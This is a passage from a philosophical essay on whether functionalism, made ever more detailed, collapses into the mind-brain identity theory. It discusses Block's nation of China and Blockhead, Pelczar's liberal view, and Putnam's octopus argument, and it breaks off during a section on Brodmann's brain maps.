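# Whether functionalism, specified in ever finer detail, becomes the mind-brain identity theory

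## What functionalism and the identity theory say, and how the level of detail divides them

The mind-brain identity theory holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Pain, for instance, is a certain pattern of activity in certain nerve cells. Functionalism holds that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. Philosophers developed functionalism in the 1960s largely because they thought the identity theory implied that nothing without a brain like ours could have a mind.

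But causal relations can be described in more or less detail. Functionalists who describe them coarsely risk attributing minds to things that have none. If they instead describe the relations molecule by molecule, perhaps only a brain will fit the description, and functionalism would then seem to have turned back into the identity theory, which its founders wanted to replace.

### Two theories of pain

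The modern identity theory began with papers that U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart published in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* recounts Place's comparison with lightning. "Lightning" and "electric discharge" differ in meaning, and people recognize lightning by looking at the sky but needed theory and experiment to learn about the discharge. Yet lightning is an electric discharge, not a separate thing that accompanies one. Identity theorists hold that sensations are brain processes in the same way, and that people had to discover this. Aristotle thought the brain's function was to cool the blood, and he could not have corrected that mistake by reflecting on the word "pain".

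The identity theory is about types. The string "1 1 2" contains three numerals but only two types of numeral, and in the same way two people with toothache have two particular pains of one type. Most functionalists accept the fairly modest claim that each particular pain is some physical event. The identity theorist also claims that all pains have something physical in common and that this is what makes them pains. Hill (2019) points out in *Mind, identity theory of* that kinds of experience and kinds of neural state would then have to correspond one to one.

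The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates functionalism with a deliberately simple account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. This pattern of causes and effects is the *role* of pain. The physical state that fills the role in a given creature is the *realizer*. Philosophers' usual candidate for the realizer in humans is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, though the example doesn't depend on the neuroscience being right. A carburettor is also defined by its role. It is whatever mixes fuel and air for an engine, and the part that does this in a Ford may look nothing like the one in a Mercedes.

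If physically different states can fill the same role, mental states are *multiply realizable*. Hilary Putnam used this possibility to argue against the identity theory in 1967, and his best-known example is the octopus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents his argument with two premises. The first is that at least some mental kinds can be realized by distinct physical kinds. The second is that no such mental kind is identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that at least some mental kinds are not identical to any single physical kind.

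In this form the argument is valid. Early critics disputed what multiple realizability shows about identity and reduction, and attacks on the first premise became fashionable only later. The identity theorists thought that their identities held by natural law, so Putnam could support that premise with any *nomologically possible* creature, meaning any creature that the actual laws of nature permit, whether or not it exists. One possible android in pain without the brain state would be enough.

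### Is pain the role, or the thing that fills it?

Suppose C-fibre firing fills the pain role in humans. Functionalists disagree about what pain itself then is.

Role functionalists say that pain is the property of having some state that fills the role. This is a second-order property, meaning that to have it is to have some other property that meets a condition, in this case filling the role. C-fibre firing is a first-order property, and only one of many that might meet the condition.

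David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong took the other view, on which pain is whatever fills the role. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, reduces the argument to three lines:

- Mental state M is the occupant of the M-role. (This is part of what the word for M means.)
- Physical state P is the occupant of the M-role. (This is for science to discover.)
- Therefore M is P.

Lewis's theory is an identity theory at every level of detail. However coarsely or finely he specifies the M-role, a brain state fills it in human beings, so human pain is a brain state. Lewis remarked that he did not know whether he was a functionalist, given how people fought over the word.

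The obvious worry is that something other than C-fibres might fill the role in another creature. Lewis replied that such identities hold relative to a kind of creature, just as the winning lottery number can be 3 one week and 61 the next without contradiction. The reply is good but limited, since pointing to the number 3 wouldn't explain what makes a number a winner. Block (2007) argues similarly in *What Is Functionalism?* that if human pain is one physical state and canine pain another, only their shared role makes both of them pain. He adds that Lewis accepted this, because Lewis took "pain" to name a brain state in us but *having pain* to be the functional property of being in some state with the right role. Lewis therefore also needs to know how much detail the role includes, because that determines who has pain.

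Jaegwon Kim went further and denied that there is any such general property. According to David's (1997) reconstruction in *Kim's Functionalism*, human pain and dog pain are each a physical state, and beyond them there is only our *concept* of pain, which covers both. David describes the result as the old identity theory, applied to all the mental states that Kim recognizes.

Role functionalists can say that two creatures with the same organization are literally in the same mental state, which was the original appeal of functionalism. Realizer functionalists can more easily explain how mental states cause behaviour. If the firing of C-fibres fully explains why someone winced, it is unclear what the second-order property contributes. The collapse argument threatens role functionalism, which is what most philosophers now mean by "functionalism".

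### Too many minds or too few

Ned Block's essay *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) calls a theory of mind *liberal* if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and *chauvinist* if it withholds mental states from things that have them. Functionalists had already made both complaints against rival theories. They held that behaviourism, which defines mental states by dispositions to behave, was too liberal, and that the identity theory was chauvinist because it denied mental states to anything without a brain. Block argued that functionalists could avoid liberalism only by becoming chauvinist themselves.

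Block also argued that functionalism can be too liberal, attributing minds to systems that lack them. One of his examples is a nation of people who pass radio messages in the pattern of a human mind. The natural remedy is to specify the functional role in more detail, and William Lycan proposed adding much of human physiology to the psychological theory that defines it. Block replies in *What is Functionalism?* (1996), an encyclopedia article with the same title as the earlier essay, that this makes chauvinism worse, because the more detailed description will not fit an intelligent creature whose physiology differs from ours.

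The same trouble affects inputs and outputs, which a functional description has to mention. If the description lists them only as "input 1" and "output 1", a national economy could satisfy it. If it mentions arms, legs and sounds, it leaves out anything with a different body. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block imagines a person so badly burned that they communicate best by brain waves, with an exciting thought for a dot and a dull one for a dash. The brain is then part of the person's output device, so if brains and their possible substitutes are too varied to share a physical description, as functionalists insist, outputs are too varied as well. Block doubted that any description of inputs and outputs avoids both faults, but he offered this as a shift in the burden of proof, not as a refutation.

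Both charges assume some knowledge of which things have minds, but no instrument can detect a mind. In practice, the charge of liberalism relies on cases that strike almost everyone as mindless. Block grants that such intuitions are fallible, so an argument that depends on them should use very clear cases.

### A drinks machine, described four times

The simplest kind of functionalism represents a role as a table. Block's example, adapted from R. J. Nelson, is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). It has two states, S1 and S2.

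| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| A dime goes in | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to S1 |

S2 is evidently the state of having five cents' credit, but the table does not contain the word "credit", and it does not need to. One can define S1 from the table alone. A device is in S1 if there are two properties, P and Q, such that the device now has P, and:

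- with P, a nickel produces nothing and a change to Q, while a dime produces a Coke and no change;
- with Q, a nickel produces a Coke and a change to P, while a dime produces a Coke, a nickel and a change to P.

In symbols, where T stands for those two conditions taken together:

x is in S1 ↔ ∃P ∃Q [ T(P, Q) and x has P ]

Variables have replaced the names of the states, a technique that comes from the logician Frank Ramsey. Lewis used it to define all mental states at once. His method takes a psychological theory, replaces "pain", "worry" and the rest with variables, and keeps the terms for inputs and outputs. On this definition, to be in pain is to have the property that stands in the place of "pain". Functionalists claim that a vastly larger table, or a theory that does the same job, captures what wanting is. They don't think that a drinks machine wants a dime.

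A device has to satisfy the whole table, including the squares that are never used. In Block's example, someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. Anyone can afterwards pair the bucket's successive physical states with the successive states of some automaton. But this doesn't show that the bucket satisfies the automaton's table, because the pairing implies nothing about what the bucket would have done if the input had been different. A real drinks machine in S1 would give a Coke if someone put in a dime, even if nobody ever does.

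Suppose the original is one particular mechanical machine. A spring drives it, and a lever that the coin tips over stores the credit. Four other systems might have the same organization. The first is a mechanical machine of another make, which stores the credit in the position of a toothed wheel. The second is electronic and stores it in a memory circuit. The third is a clerk in a booth, who writes the credit in a ledger and pushes drinks through a flap. The fourth is an atom-for-atom copy of the original.

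**The table alone.** All four qualify, and so would many stranger things, because the table doesn't specify a material or even a location. In the essay reprinted in 2007, Block mentions a Coke machine whose parts are scattered all over the world and connected by radio.

Suppose the description now adds timing to the table, and the original delivers a drink within two seconds of the coin. The clerk, who has to find the right page, takes half a minute and so no longer fits the description. The other three still fit, as would a clerk who worked quickly enough.

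If the specification covers power as well as the table and timing, it rules out the electronic machine. The original draws three watts from its spring while it dispenses a drink and nothing while it waits, and the rival mechanical machine happens to do the same. The electronic one draws a watt all night to keep its memory circuit live. The requirement doesn't exclude all electronic machines, though, because an engineer could meet it by fitting a memory that needs no power to hold its contents and tuning the motor to three watts.

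**The table, timing, power and forces.** The description now states which part pushes on which, how hard, and when. A toothed wheel does not push the way a lever does, so the second mechanical machine does not fit the description. Of the four, only the exact copy still fits, although a copy made of a different alloy might also fit if its parts carried the same forces.

| What the description includes | Other mechanical machine | Electronic machine | Clerk with ledger | Exact copy |
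|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Table, timing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Table, timing, power | yes | no | no | yes |
| Table, timing, power, forces | no | no | no | yes |

The *grain* of a description is its level of detail, and each row of this table has a finer grain than the row above it. The *functional organization* of a device is its whole pattern of causal relations among inputs, internal states and outputs at a given grain. Two devices are *functional isomorphs* at that grain if they have the same organization and are in corresponding states. The clerk is a functional isomorph of the original only at the grain of the first row, so the question of whether they have the same organization is incomplete unless it specifies a grain.

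The descriptions differ in *vocabulary* as well as in grain, the amount of detail they give. The first uses terms like coins, drinks and one state leading to another, while the later ones use seconds, watts and forces. Vocabulary and grain can vary separately. For example, adding a state in which the device checks the coin before it releases the drink would refine the first table without any physics. The new table would exclude any machine that skips the check, whatever its material, but would still fit a clerk who checks every coin.

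It is also not obvious that each added detail matters to what one is describing. The owner of a drinks machine can decide whether its speed counts, but the claim that speed matters to having a mind needs an argument, and Block argues against it. He says people might one day meet intelligent beings so slow that humans could follow their conversation only in time-lapse films, and he sees no reason to deny them minds because they are slow.

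### The class can only shrink

The pattern in the drinks-machine example is general. Let b be the state of someone's brain while in pain, and let [b]g be the class of all nomologically possible systems that match b at grain g. Take a finer grain, h, which keeps every distinction in g and adds others. Any system that matches b at h also matches b at g, so [b]h is a subset of [b]g. Refining the description can remove systems from the class or leave it unchanged, but it can never add any.

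This holds only where one grain refines the other. A description that includes timing but not power and one that includes power but not timing are both finer than the bare table, but neither is finer than the other. A description can therefore be refined from the coarsest grain down to physics in many ways, which may rule out systems in different orders.

Philosophers have in effect worked with a few of these grains for decades. In a note to *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block arranges three of them in a hierarchy. Systems can be alike in behaviour, in the causal relations among the states that common-sense psychology recognizes, or in all the causal relations that a scientific psychology would uncover, including those among unconscious processes. Systems alike in the third way are also alike in the other two, but not conversely. The usual objection to psychofunctionalism, the version of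 functionalism that relies on scientific psychology, is what one would expect at a finer grain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is that creatures sharing only the rough causal pattern of our states would not count as sharing our minds.

A functionalist wants a grain that excludes every plainly mindless system but still includes something that is not brain-like. The first aim favors a finer grain, and the second a coarser one. If a grain excludes all the mindless systems, so does every refinement of it, and if a grain leaves only brain-like systems, so does every refinement of that one. The functionalist therefore needs a grain fine enough to meet the first aim but not so fine that it fails the second.

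Such a level of detail may not exist, depending on the order in which systems drop out. Someone who wanted to exclude the clerk and keep the electronic machine could stop at timing. No row of the table does the reverse, because timing excludes the clerk before power excludes the machine. The functionalist likewise has no suitable place to stop if the last mindless impostor matches the brain more closely than any silicon mind or alien does.

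Block rejects descriptions that pick out the desired systems merely by listing them, such as "has a human brain, or has whatever those intelligent aliens have". His reason is that even an infinitely long list does not identify what pain-feeling creatures have in common that makes them feel pain. Functionalists used to raise the same objection when identity theorists resorted to lists. A grain therefore helps the functionalist only if it comes with a reason for thinking that sameness of organization at that grain suffices for sameness of mind. A grain put forward with such a reason is a *stopping point*.

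### The collapse argument

The suspicion that functionalism has no stopping point short of the brain itself can now take the form of an argument.

1. According to functionalism, a system has a mental state if it fills the role of that state as described at some grain. The functionalist must therefore choose a grain.
2. At coarse grains, some plainly mindless systems fill the role, so the right grain must be finer than those.
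3. No intermediate grain is a stopping point. Any reason for adding one layer of detail is equally a reason for adding the next, down to molecules or quantum states.
4. At the finest grain, the only nomologically possible systems that fill the role are brains and near-duplicates of brains.
5. According to the identity theory, with brain states described at the same grain, those same systems have the mental state, and no others do.
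6. So on both theories the same nomologically possible systems have the mental state. (From 1 to 5.)
7. If a functional property and a brain property belong to the same nomologically possible systems, they are one property.
8. So the functional property with which the functionalist identifies the mental state is a brain property. (From 6 and 7.)

The second premise is a charge of liberalism against functionalism, and the fourth gives grounds for a charge of chauvinism. The third explains how the functionalist moves from facing the first charge to facing the second. The fifth is that identity theorists must also choose a level of detail. No two people's brains match molecule for molecule, so an identity theorist who wants to say that two people have the same kind of pain must group detailed brain states together and treat the members of each group as the same, which is called *coarse-graining*.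 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neuroscientists classify neural states more coarsely than the early identity theorists assumed.

Lines 6 and 8 describe different collapses. Line 6 is a *collapse in extension*: the two theories agree on which nomologically possible systems have the mental state. Line 8 is a *collapse in nature*, which is stronger, because two properties can belong to exactly the same things and still be distinct. For example, metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, and the Wiedemann-Franz law connects the two properties, but Block remarks that it would be silly to conclude that thermal conductivity *is* electrical conductivity. Getting from line 6 to line 8 requires premise 7 or another premise that supports the same inference.

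The definitions of the functional property and the brain property also differ in form. On the role view, to be in pain is to have some property or other that fills the role. If the laws of nature allowed only one property to fill it, the definition would still contain the phrase "some property or other", just as "the winner, whoever that is" does not become a person's name when only one runner enters the race. The dispute over premise 7 is whether this difference in wording marks a difference between the properties.

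If functionalism collapsed into the identity theory in extension, functionalists could no longer attribute minds to silicon systems or to aliens built unlike us, the cases that had made their theory look more generous than its rival. They could still maintain that a brain state is pain because of what it does, not what it is made of. If the theories also collapsed in nature, the two sides could no longer disagree even about that, since there would be only one property for them to describe.

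## The nation of China and Blockhead: descriptions too coarse to exclude mindless systems

The collapse argument depends on the claim that coarse descriptions fit something that plainly has no mind. The standard evidence for this claim is two thought experiments by Block. In one, from 1978, a crowd of people runs a human-looking body. In the other, from 1981, a machine holds a conversation by finding every reply in a list. The two raise different objections, because a more detailed description excludes the machine but may not exclude the crowd.

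### A body run by a crowd

Block begins with what he calls a homunculi-headed robot, which has a human-looking body and a hollow head. Inside the head, nerves from the sense organs end at a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that lead to the muscles. The head also contains a group of little men and a card on the wall that shows a single letter. Each man carries out one square of a machine table like the drinks machine's, but enormously larger. One man, for example, waits until the card shows G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

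In the national version, the billion people of China replace the little men. They communicate with the body and with one another by two-way radio, and satellites display the letter that marks the system's current state. Their government has agreed to run a human mind for an hour. An hour is long enough because even a system that exists only for a moment can be set up so that it would follow the whole table. A flood on the Yangtze would ruin the simulation, just as a bomb would ruin a computer.

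For that hour the nation satisfies the machine table of a particular person, so the simplest functionalist theory implies that the nation is in every mental state that the person is in. Block doubted that the nation would have any mental states, and especially that it would have *qualia*, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. If the nation feels nothing, it can be in the table state that is supposed to be pain without being in pain, so pain is not that state.

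Block admits that a lump of grey tissue isn't obviously capable of having feelings either. But people know that they have both brains and feelings, so they know that brains can support feelings, and they have no comparable evidence about nations. The body's wincing isn't such evidence, because its designers built it to wince when a person would, which explains the wincing without assuming any pain.

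The nation satisfies a very coarse description, a table that assigns the whole system one total state at a time, shown by the letter on the card. Someone who has a toothache, remembers the dentist's number and wants a coffee is in several states at once, each with its own effects. A scientific psychology would describe mechanisms such as memory stores and comparisons between stored items, and the nation fails that description because it need not contain anything that corresponds to them.

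### More detail, same crowd

Requiring the right psychological mechanisms is the natural remedy, but it does not exclude the crowd, whose members can carry them out. Block imagines a second system in which one little man produces items from a list, another checks whether two items match, and so on, until every true theory of human psychology is true of the whole. He thinks this system would have some mental states. If remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like object, and one of the men has stored the right object, there is reason to say that the system remembers. His only remaining doubt is about qualia, which he suspects are not part of psychology's subject matter.

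In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) describe a version of the nation of China in which each citizen does the job of one neuron. Each has a phone that displays the caller's number, and instructions about which numbers to dial when certain others call. They concede that China has too few people, that the calls would take too long and that the citizens would get bored. But no law of nature rules out a large enough population, and slowness disqualifies the nation only if the functional description specifies how long the steps take.

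The neuron-by-neuron table is much finer than the original one, but its entries have the same form: if these elements are on, that one comes on. People with radios can follow any instruction of that form, even if each person is assigned a single synapse. To exclude people, the description would have to include voltages, concentrations or milliseconds, which would change its vocabulary as well as its level of detail.

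At this level of detail, it is also less clear that the nation should be excluded. In a note, Block admits that intuition "seems to founder" on a billion little men who each simulate one neuron. The collapse argument depends on systems that are *plainly* mindless. The nation is a good example when a single letter on a card represents its whole mental state, but a much weaker one when it simulates a brain neuron by neuron.

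### Disputing the intuition, or restricting the parts

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson deny the intuition. They suspect that it arises because the nation is too large for anyone to see as one thing. An intelligent being the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals and might conclude that the brain had no intelligence.

Lycan had made the same point with an observer shrunk to the size of a molecule. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, grants that this changes one's intuitions. He responds by replacing the crowd with a single homunculus, whose attention to one column of the table serves as the state of the whole system, so that no one could overlook the whole by focusing on its parts. But this works only for the coarse table, where the intuition was already strong, because one man's attention cannot be in the separate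 states of billions of neurons at once.

Putnam tried to exclude such cases by stipulation. Nothing that feels pain, he proposed, can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization that suffices for pain. He was thinking of swarms of bees. Block tries several readings of the condition:

- If it disqualifies only systems made up *entirely* of such parts, the homunculi-headed robot survives, because its mechanical body is not sentient.
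- If one sentient part is enough to disqualify a system, pregnant women do not feel pain.
- If the sentient parts must also play a crucial role in giving the whole its organization, the robot is out, but so are some beings who surely feel pain.

To support the last point, Block describes a region of the universe whose inhabitants are smaller than electrons. They fly tiny ships that imitate our elementary particles so well that groups of ships behave like oxygen and carbon. After eating and breathing there for a few years, a human settler is made mostly of ships. The chemistry of the settler's synapses has not changed, and Block sees no reason to think the settler has stopped feeling pain.

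Putnam's condition is also a weak answer to the question of grain, because it restricts what the parts may be but leaves the description as coarse as before. If a mindless relay replaced each citizen, the system would run the same table on parts that the condition allows. Anyone who thought the table too coarse to suffice for a mind would still think so.

### Blockhead

In his 1981 essay, Block argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever one is asked. He considers the finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. Programmers keep the strings in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds a string that begins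 with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

Block says that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though it talks as well as Aunt Bertha does. He argues that a machine of the same kind that came into being by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple, so his objection is not merely that someone else composed the replies. A list could also cover a creature's bodily behaviour if its senses distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time. Philosophers now call a creature run by such a list a Blockhead.

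Blockhead satisfies any description that mentions only inputs and outputs. It is harder to say which finer description it fails, as a look-up version of the drinks machine shows. This version lists all 2,046 sequences of up to ten nickels and dimes, with what comes out after each. It has no obvious counterparts to the two states S1 and S2, but its entries can be divided into those that leave five cents in credit and all the others. Until the list runs out, being at an entry in the first group has exactly the causes and effects of S2, and being at one in the second has those of S1. So a table of total states does not exclude the look-up machine unless the functionalist also forbids such groupings.

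A description that requires several distinct states at once, each affecting the others in its own way, excludes Blockhead, because Blockhead's only state is its current place in the list.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson find a related fault in how Blockhead changes over time. At any moment the machine is searching one part of the list, which they call the active node. The previous node and the latest input determine which node becomes active next, but they don't affect its contents, which were there from the start. In a person, the content of Tuesday's thoughts depends on the content of Monday's in rich and complicated ways. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson regard this dependence as part of the ordinary conception of belief, so on their view a functionalism based on common sense already excludes Blockhead.

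Requirements on internal processing exclude Blockhead permanently, but they exclude the nation of China only until its citizens get new instructions. If the citizens follow instructions for simulating a brain neuron by neuron, the nation acquires the inner states it lacked. Blockhead cannot acquire those states and remain Blockhead, because a machine that had them would no longer be working from a list.

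Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Blockhead's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Blockhead gives functionalists no reason to consider a system's inner processes.

Blockhead would also have to be enormous. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. This is a fair reply to his opponents in 1981, but the collapse argument concerns nomologically possible systems, and a complete Blockhead is probably not one. Block suggests ways to shrink the machine, such as restricting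 the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or imitating a bored person who barely listens. The smaller machine might pass for somebody, but it would not match a given person's responses to everything.

### The problem of inputs and outputs

Only the words for inputs and outputs tie a functional definition to anything in particular, and a functionalist has to choose how specific to make those words.

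In the nation example, Block specified inputs and outputs as nerve impulses in the artificial body, which no machine or alien without nerves could have. Specifying outputs as limb movements would rule out a snake-like creature with a mind, or one that handles objects and communicates by emitting strong magnetic fields. If inputs and outputs are merely numbered, an economy could satisfy the description. Block imagines a wealthy sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and manipulates it until it has the same organization as he does. Its inputs and outputs would be credits and debits, and its internal states could be any economic magnitudes he liked, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block thinks that if anything about minds is certain, it is that the economy of Bolivia could not have one.

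| Description of inputs and outputs | Trouble |
|---|---|
| Nerve impulses | Excludes minds without nerves |
| Limb movements, sounds, light | Excludes minds with other bodies |
| Numbers only | Admits a rigged economy |
| Actions, such as punching an offender | Uses the mental terms that functionalism set out to define |

Adding internal detail does not solve this problem, because if the sheik can copy a small table, he can in principle copy a neuron-by-neuron one with more work. Conversely, if the outputs are limb movements, a creature with the wrong limbs is excluded however permissive the internal description is. The functionalist therefore has to find a suitable level of detail separately for the internal states and for the inputs and outputs.

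Block argues that common sense cannot draw the line between a mind and its input and output devices, though a scientific psychology would have a better chance. He imagines clinics that remove brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their owners' bodies by radio. If an accident destroys a body while its brain is out, the brain may go on thinking even though it can no longer move any limbs.

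Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use the system's inputs and outputs to defend functionalism. If the population of China runs its program with no robot attached, there is no obviously right way to connect its inputs and outputs with the world, and they say it is merely crunching numbers. Requiring the right kind of connection would probably also rule out Bolivia's economy, whose balance of payments has no natural connection with the things the sheik thinks about. But functionalists still have to say what the right kind of connection is without describing it in terms of human bodies.

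### Accepting Blockhead

A functionalist could instead accept that these systems have minds. Coarse descriptions would then let in nothing mindless, and the collapse argument would fail at its second premise. Pelczar (2026), in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a position of this kind. He arranges theories of mind in order of how readily they would grant a mind to a machine:

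- Behaviourists ask only for the right behavioural dispositions.
- Input-output functionalists ask for a brain, natural or artificial, with the right input-output properties, and don't mind what happens in between.
- Mainstream functionalists also require the right neuron-level processing in between.
- Organicists require a living organism.

Pelczar puts Block among the organicists and Lewis among the input-output functionalists. Lewis's placement is debatable, since his definitions also mention causal relations among internal states. The two kinds of functionalist disagree about Blockhead, but the neuron-by-neuron nation should satisfy both.

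In Pelczar's version, a computer running a spreadsheet workbook replaces someone's brain and communicates with the body by radio. Each row pairs a pattern of signals from the senses with a pattern to send to the muscles, and gives the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the creature would always respond to a given input the same way and could never learn. Pelczar holds that the creature with the workbook has a mind indistinguishable from the original person's. Nobody could build it, because it would need more resources than the universe contains. His practical interest is in artificial neural networks that might match a brain's inputs and outputs by other means.

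His main argument is causal. Beliefs and desires are the features primarily responsible for the behaviour that people take as evidence of them. The brain's input-output properties are the features primarily responsible for that behaviour, so beliefs and desires are input-output properties. A companion argument is that natural selection favoured brains for the dispositions they give to bodies, and favoured particular internal wiring mainly as a means to those dispositions.

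"Primarily responsible" here means being the immediate cause. It is a platitude that beliefs cause behaviour, but not that they are its immediate cause. Pelczar himself says that a brain has its input-output dispositions largely because of its internal wiring. He accepts that an opponent with a good reason to think the wiring necessary could resist both arguments, so his case depends mostly on his replies to the reasons opponents have given.

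Pelczar argues well against making efficiency a requirement for intelligence. Some researchers in artificial intelligence have said that intelligence consists in avoiding searches that grow exponentially, and Blockhead does not avoid them. Pelczar answers that warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to regulate their temperature but still regulate it, and that a wasteful brain might likewise still think. Block had already rejected the efficiency requirement as ad hoc.

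Pelczar's reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson is less convincing. He points out that earlier sheets and inputs do determine which sheet is open. To answer the point that the sheets were written in advance, he imagines a demon who, before Pelczar's birth, filled a notebook with every disposition Pelczar's brain might come to have. The demon then uses the notebook to move the brain from each state to the next. Pelczar says that he would still have all his beliefs, and perhaps he would. But the demon replaces only the causation between brain states, and each state is still the state of a whole brain, with all its neurons. Blockhead lacks that structure, and the example doesn't show that a thinker can do without it.

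Reasoning is even harder for Pelczar to account for. A person who believes that the rooster is crowing, and that if it crows the sun is about to rise, may infer that the sun is about to rise. Pelczar agrees that this is an inference only if the conclusion depends on the other two beliefs, and he says that Blockhead's input-output states depend on one another in the same way. Yet all three beliefs are dispositions that Blockhead has because one particular sheet is open. With a different history, a different sheet would be open, and all three might be different. Each belief therefore depends on the history, but this does not mean that two of them produce the third. Pelczar suggests that inferring might only require the conclusion to be present, or very probable, whenever the premises are. A single sheet could meet that standard even if no belief ever influenced another.

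Pelczar makes a weaker claim about consciousness, that the laws of nature tie experience to input-output properties. He adapts an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a person called Blocky has a workbook in place of his visual cortex, and a switch swaps the workbook for a natural cortex and back. If Blocky's visual experience changed with each flip, he would not notice, because his beliefs would stay the same. Pelczar thinks no sane and sober person could miss such a change, so he concludes that the experience must stay the same too. But the beliefs are certain to stay the same only if they are input-output properties, and anyone who doubts that Blockhead has beliefs can reject the argument at that step.

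The Bolivia example also challenges Pelczar's *perimetric functionalism*. This theory identifies beliefs with properties of the brain's perimeter, namely the activation of its input and output elements and the dispositions that link them. The elements can be artificial replacements for neurons. If only the pattern of activation matters, the sheik can reproduce it with economic magnitudes, and he no longer has to copy anything that happens inside his own head. If the physical nature of the elements matters as well, some aliens will lack minds because their input and output elements are of the wrong physical kind. Pelczar says that an unfamiliar brain qualifies if it suitably resembles one already known to have a mind, but he does not try to explain what makes a resemblance suitable.

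## The octopus: whether minds and brains are compared at the same level of detail

An octopus's brain resembles a human brain much less than a dog's does, yet Putnam was certain that octopuses feel pain. If pain is one type of brain state, octopuses can feel it only if they have brain states of the same type as humans in pain. The octopus is therefore a test of whether the identity theory is chauvinistic, as the crowd and Blockhead were tests of whether functionalism is too liberal.

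Putnam published the argument in 1967 and reprinted it as *The nature of mental states* (1975). Like the identity theorists, he thinks the meaning of the word "pain" does not rule out that pain is a brain state. But he argues that another empirical hypothesis is more likely.

Putnam argues that an identity theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state such that any organism is in pain exactly when it has a suitable brain and that brain is in the state. It must be a possible state of mammal, reptile and mollusc brains, but not of the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain. The laws of nature must also guarantee that the brain of any alien in pain would be in the same state.

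Putnam grants that all creatures in pain might share one physical state. The eyes of octopuses and mammals developed from different kinds of cells and ended up with nearly the same structure, so perhaps evolution always arrives at the same physical basis for pain. But identity theorists make this claim about every mental state, so a single state that humans and octopuses clearly share, with a different physical-chemical correlate in each, would refute them. Putnam suggests hunger as an example and thinks it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. An identity theorist could still define "this human state or that octopus state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc.

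Humans and octopuses don't share a machine table either. People recognize hunger and thirst from behaviour, and would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough. Any animal that passes such tests will seem to have what Putnam calls "a certain rough kind of functional organization". He expects the probabilities of moving from one state to another to be similar across species only within wide and ill-defined limits. A great many different tables therefore count as the organization of a hungry animal, so his functional states are already coarse. He did not describe brain states as coarsely. He took identity theorists to mean physical-chemical states because they mentioned no others, and he thought that if they meant another kind, their theory would be empty until they specified it.

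### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, replied that this unequal treatment makes multiple realization look plausible. Philosophers use a broad criterion to count two mental states as the same and a narrow one to count two brain states as different. One mental state then seems to correspond to many brain states, however similar the brains are.

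In an earlier conference version with the same title, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) apply this diagnosis to hunger. An octopus and a person are both hungry in that both are inclined to seek food. But they seek different foods, by different means and in different conditions, and someone interested in those differences would say that their mental states differ too. Their minds then differ as well as their brains, so the octopus is no longer a counterexample. Someone who ignores the details of foraging should ignore the details of the brain to a similar degree.

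| | Brain states grouped coarsely | Brain states grouped finely |
|---|---|---|
| Mental states grouped coarsely | Hunger goes with one broad type of brain activity | Hunger goes with many types of brain activity |
| Mental states grouped finely | Many kinds of hunger go with one broad type of brain activity | Each kind of hunger goes with its own type of brain activity |

On this diagnosis, Putnam's argument belongs in the top right-hand cell. Bechtel and Mundale add that it makes little sense to ask whether two states are the same without specifying a respect. They complain that philosophers have compared human and octopus hunger without saying in what respect they were comparing them.

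The complaint is not quite fair to Putnam, who had a purpose in mind. He hoped for psychological laws that would hold across species, and he thought neurophysiological laws were much less likely to do so. If he was right, there is a good reason to group minds broadly and brains narrowly. The dispute then depends on whether neuroscientists can also generalize across species.

### Brodmann's areas

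Bechtel and Mundale draw their evidence from brain mapping. Philosophers talk about total states of the brain, but neuroscientists are more likely to talk about activity in a particular part of it, and they have to work out how to divide the brain into parts.

Korbinian Brodmann produced the best-known map in the early twentieth century. New stains had revealed different types of nerve cell, mostly arranged in six layers, and he divided the human cortex into 47 areas by variations in the cells and the thickness of the layers. He also examined 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave areas in different species the same number when he judged them *homologous*, meaning inherited from a common ancestor. His stated aim was to understand what the areas do.

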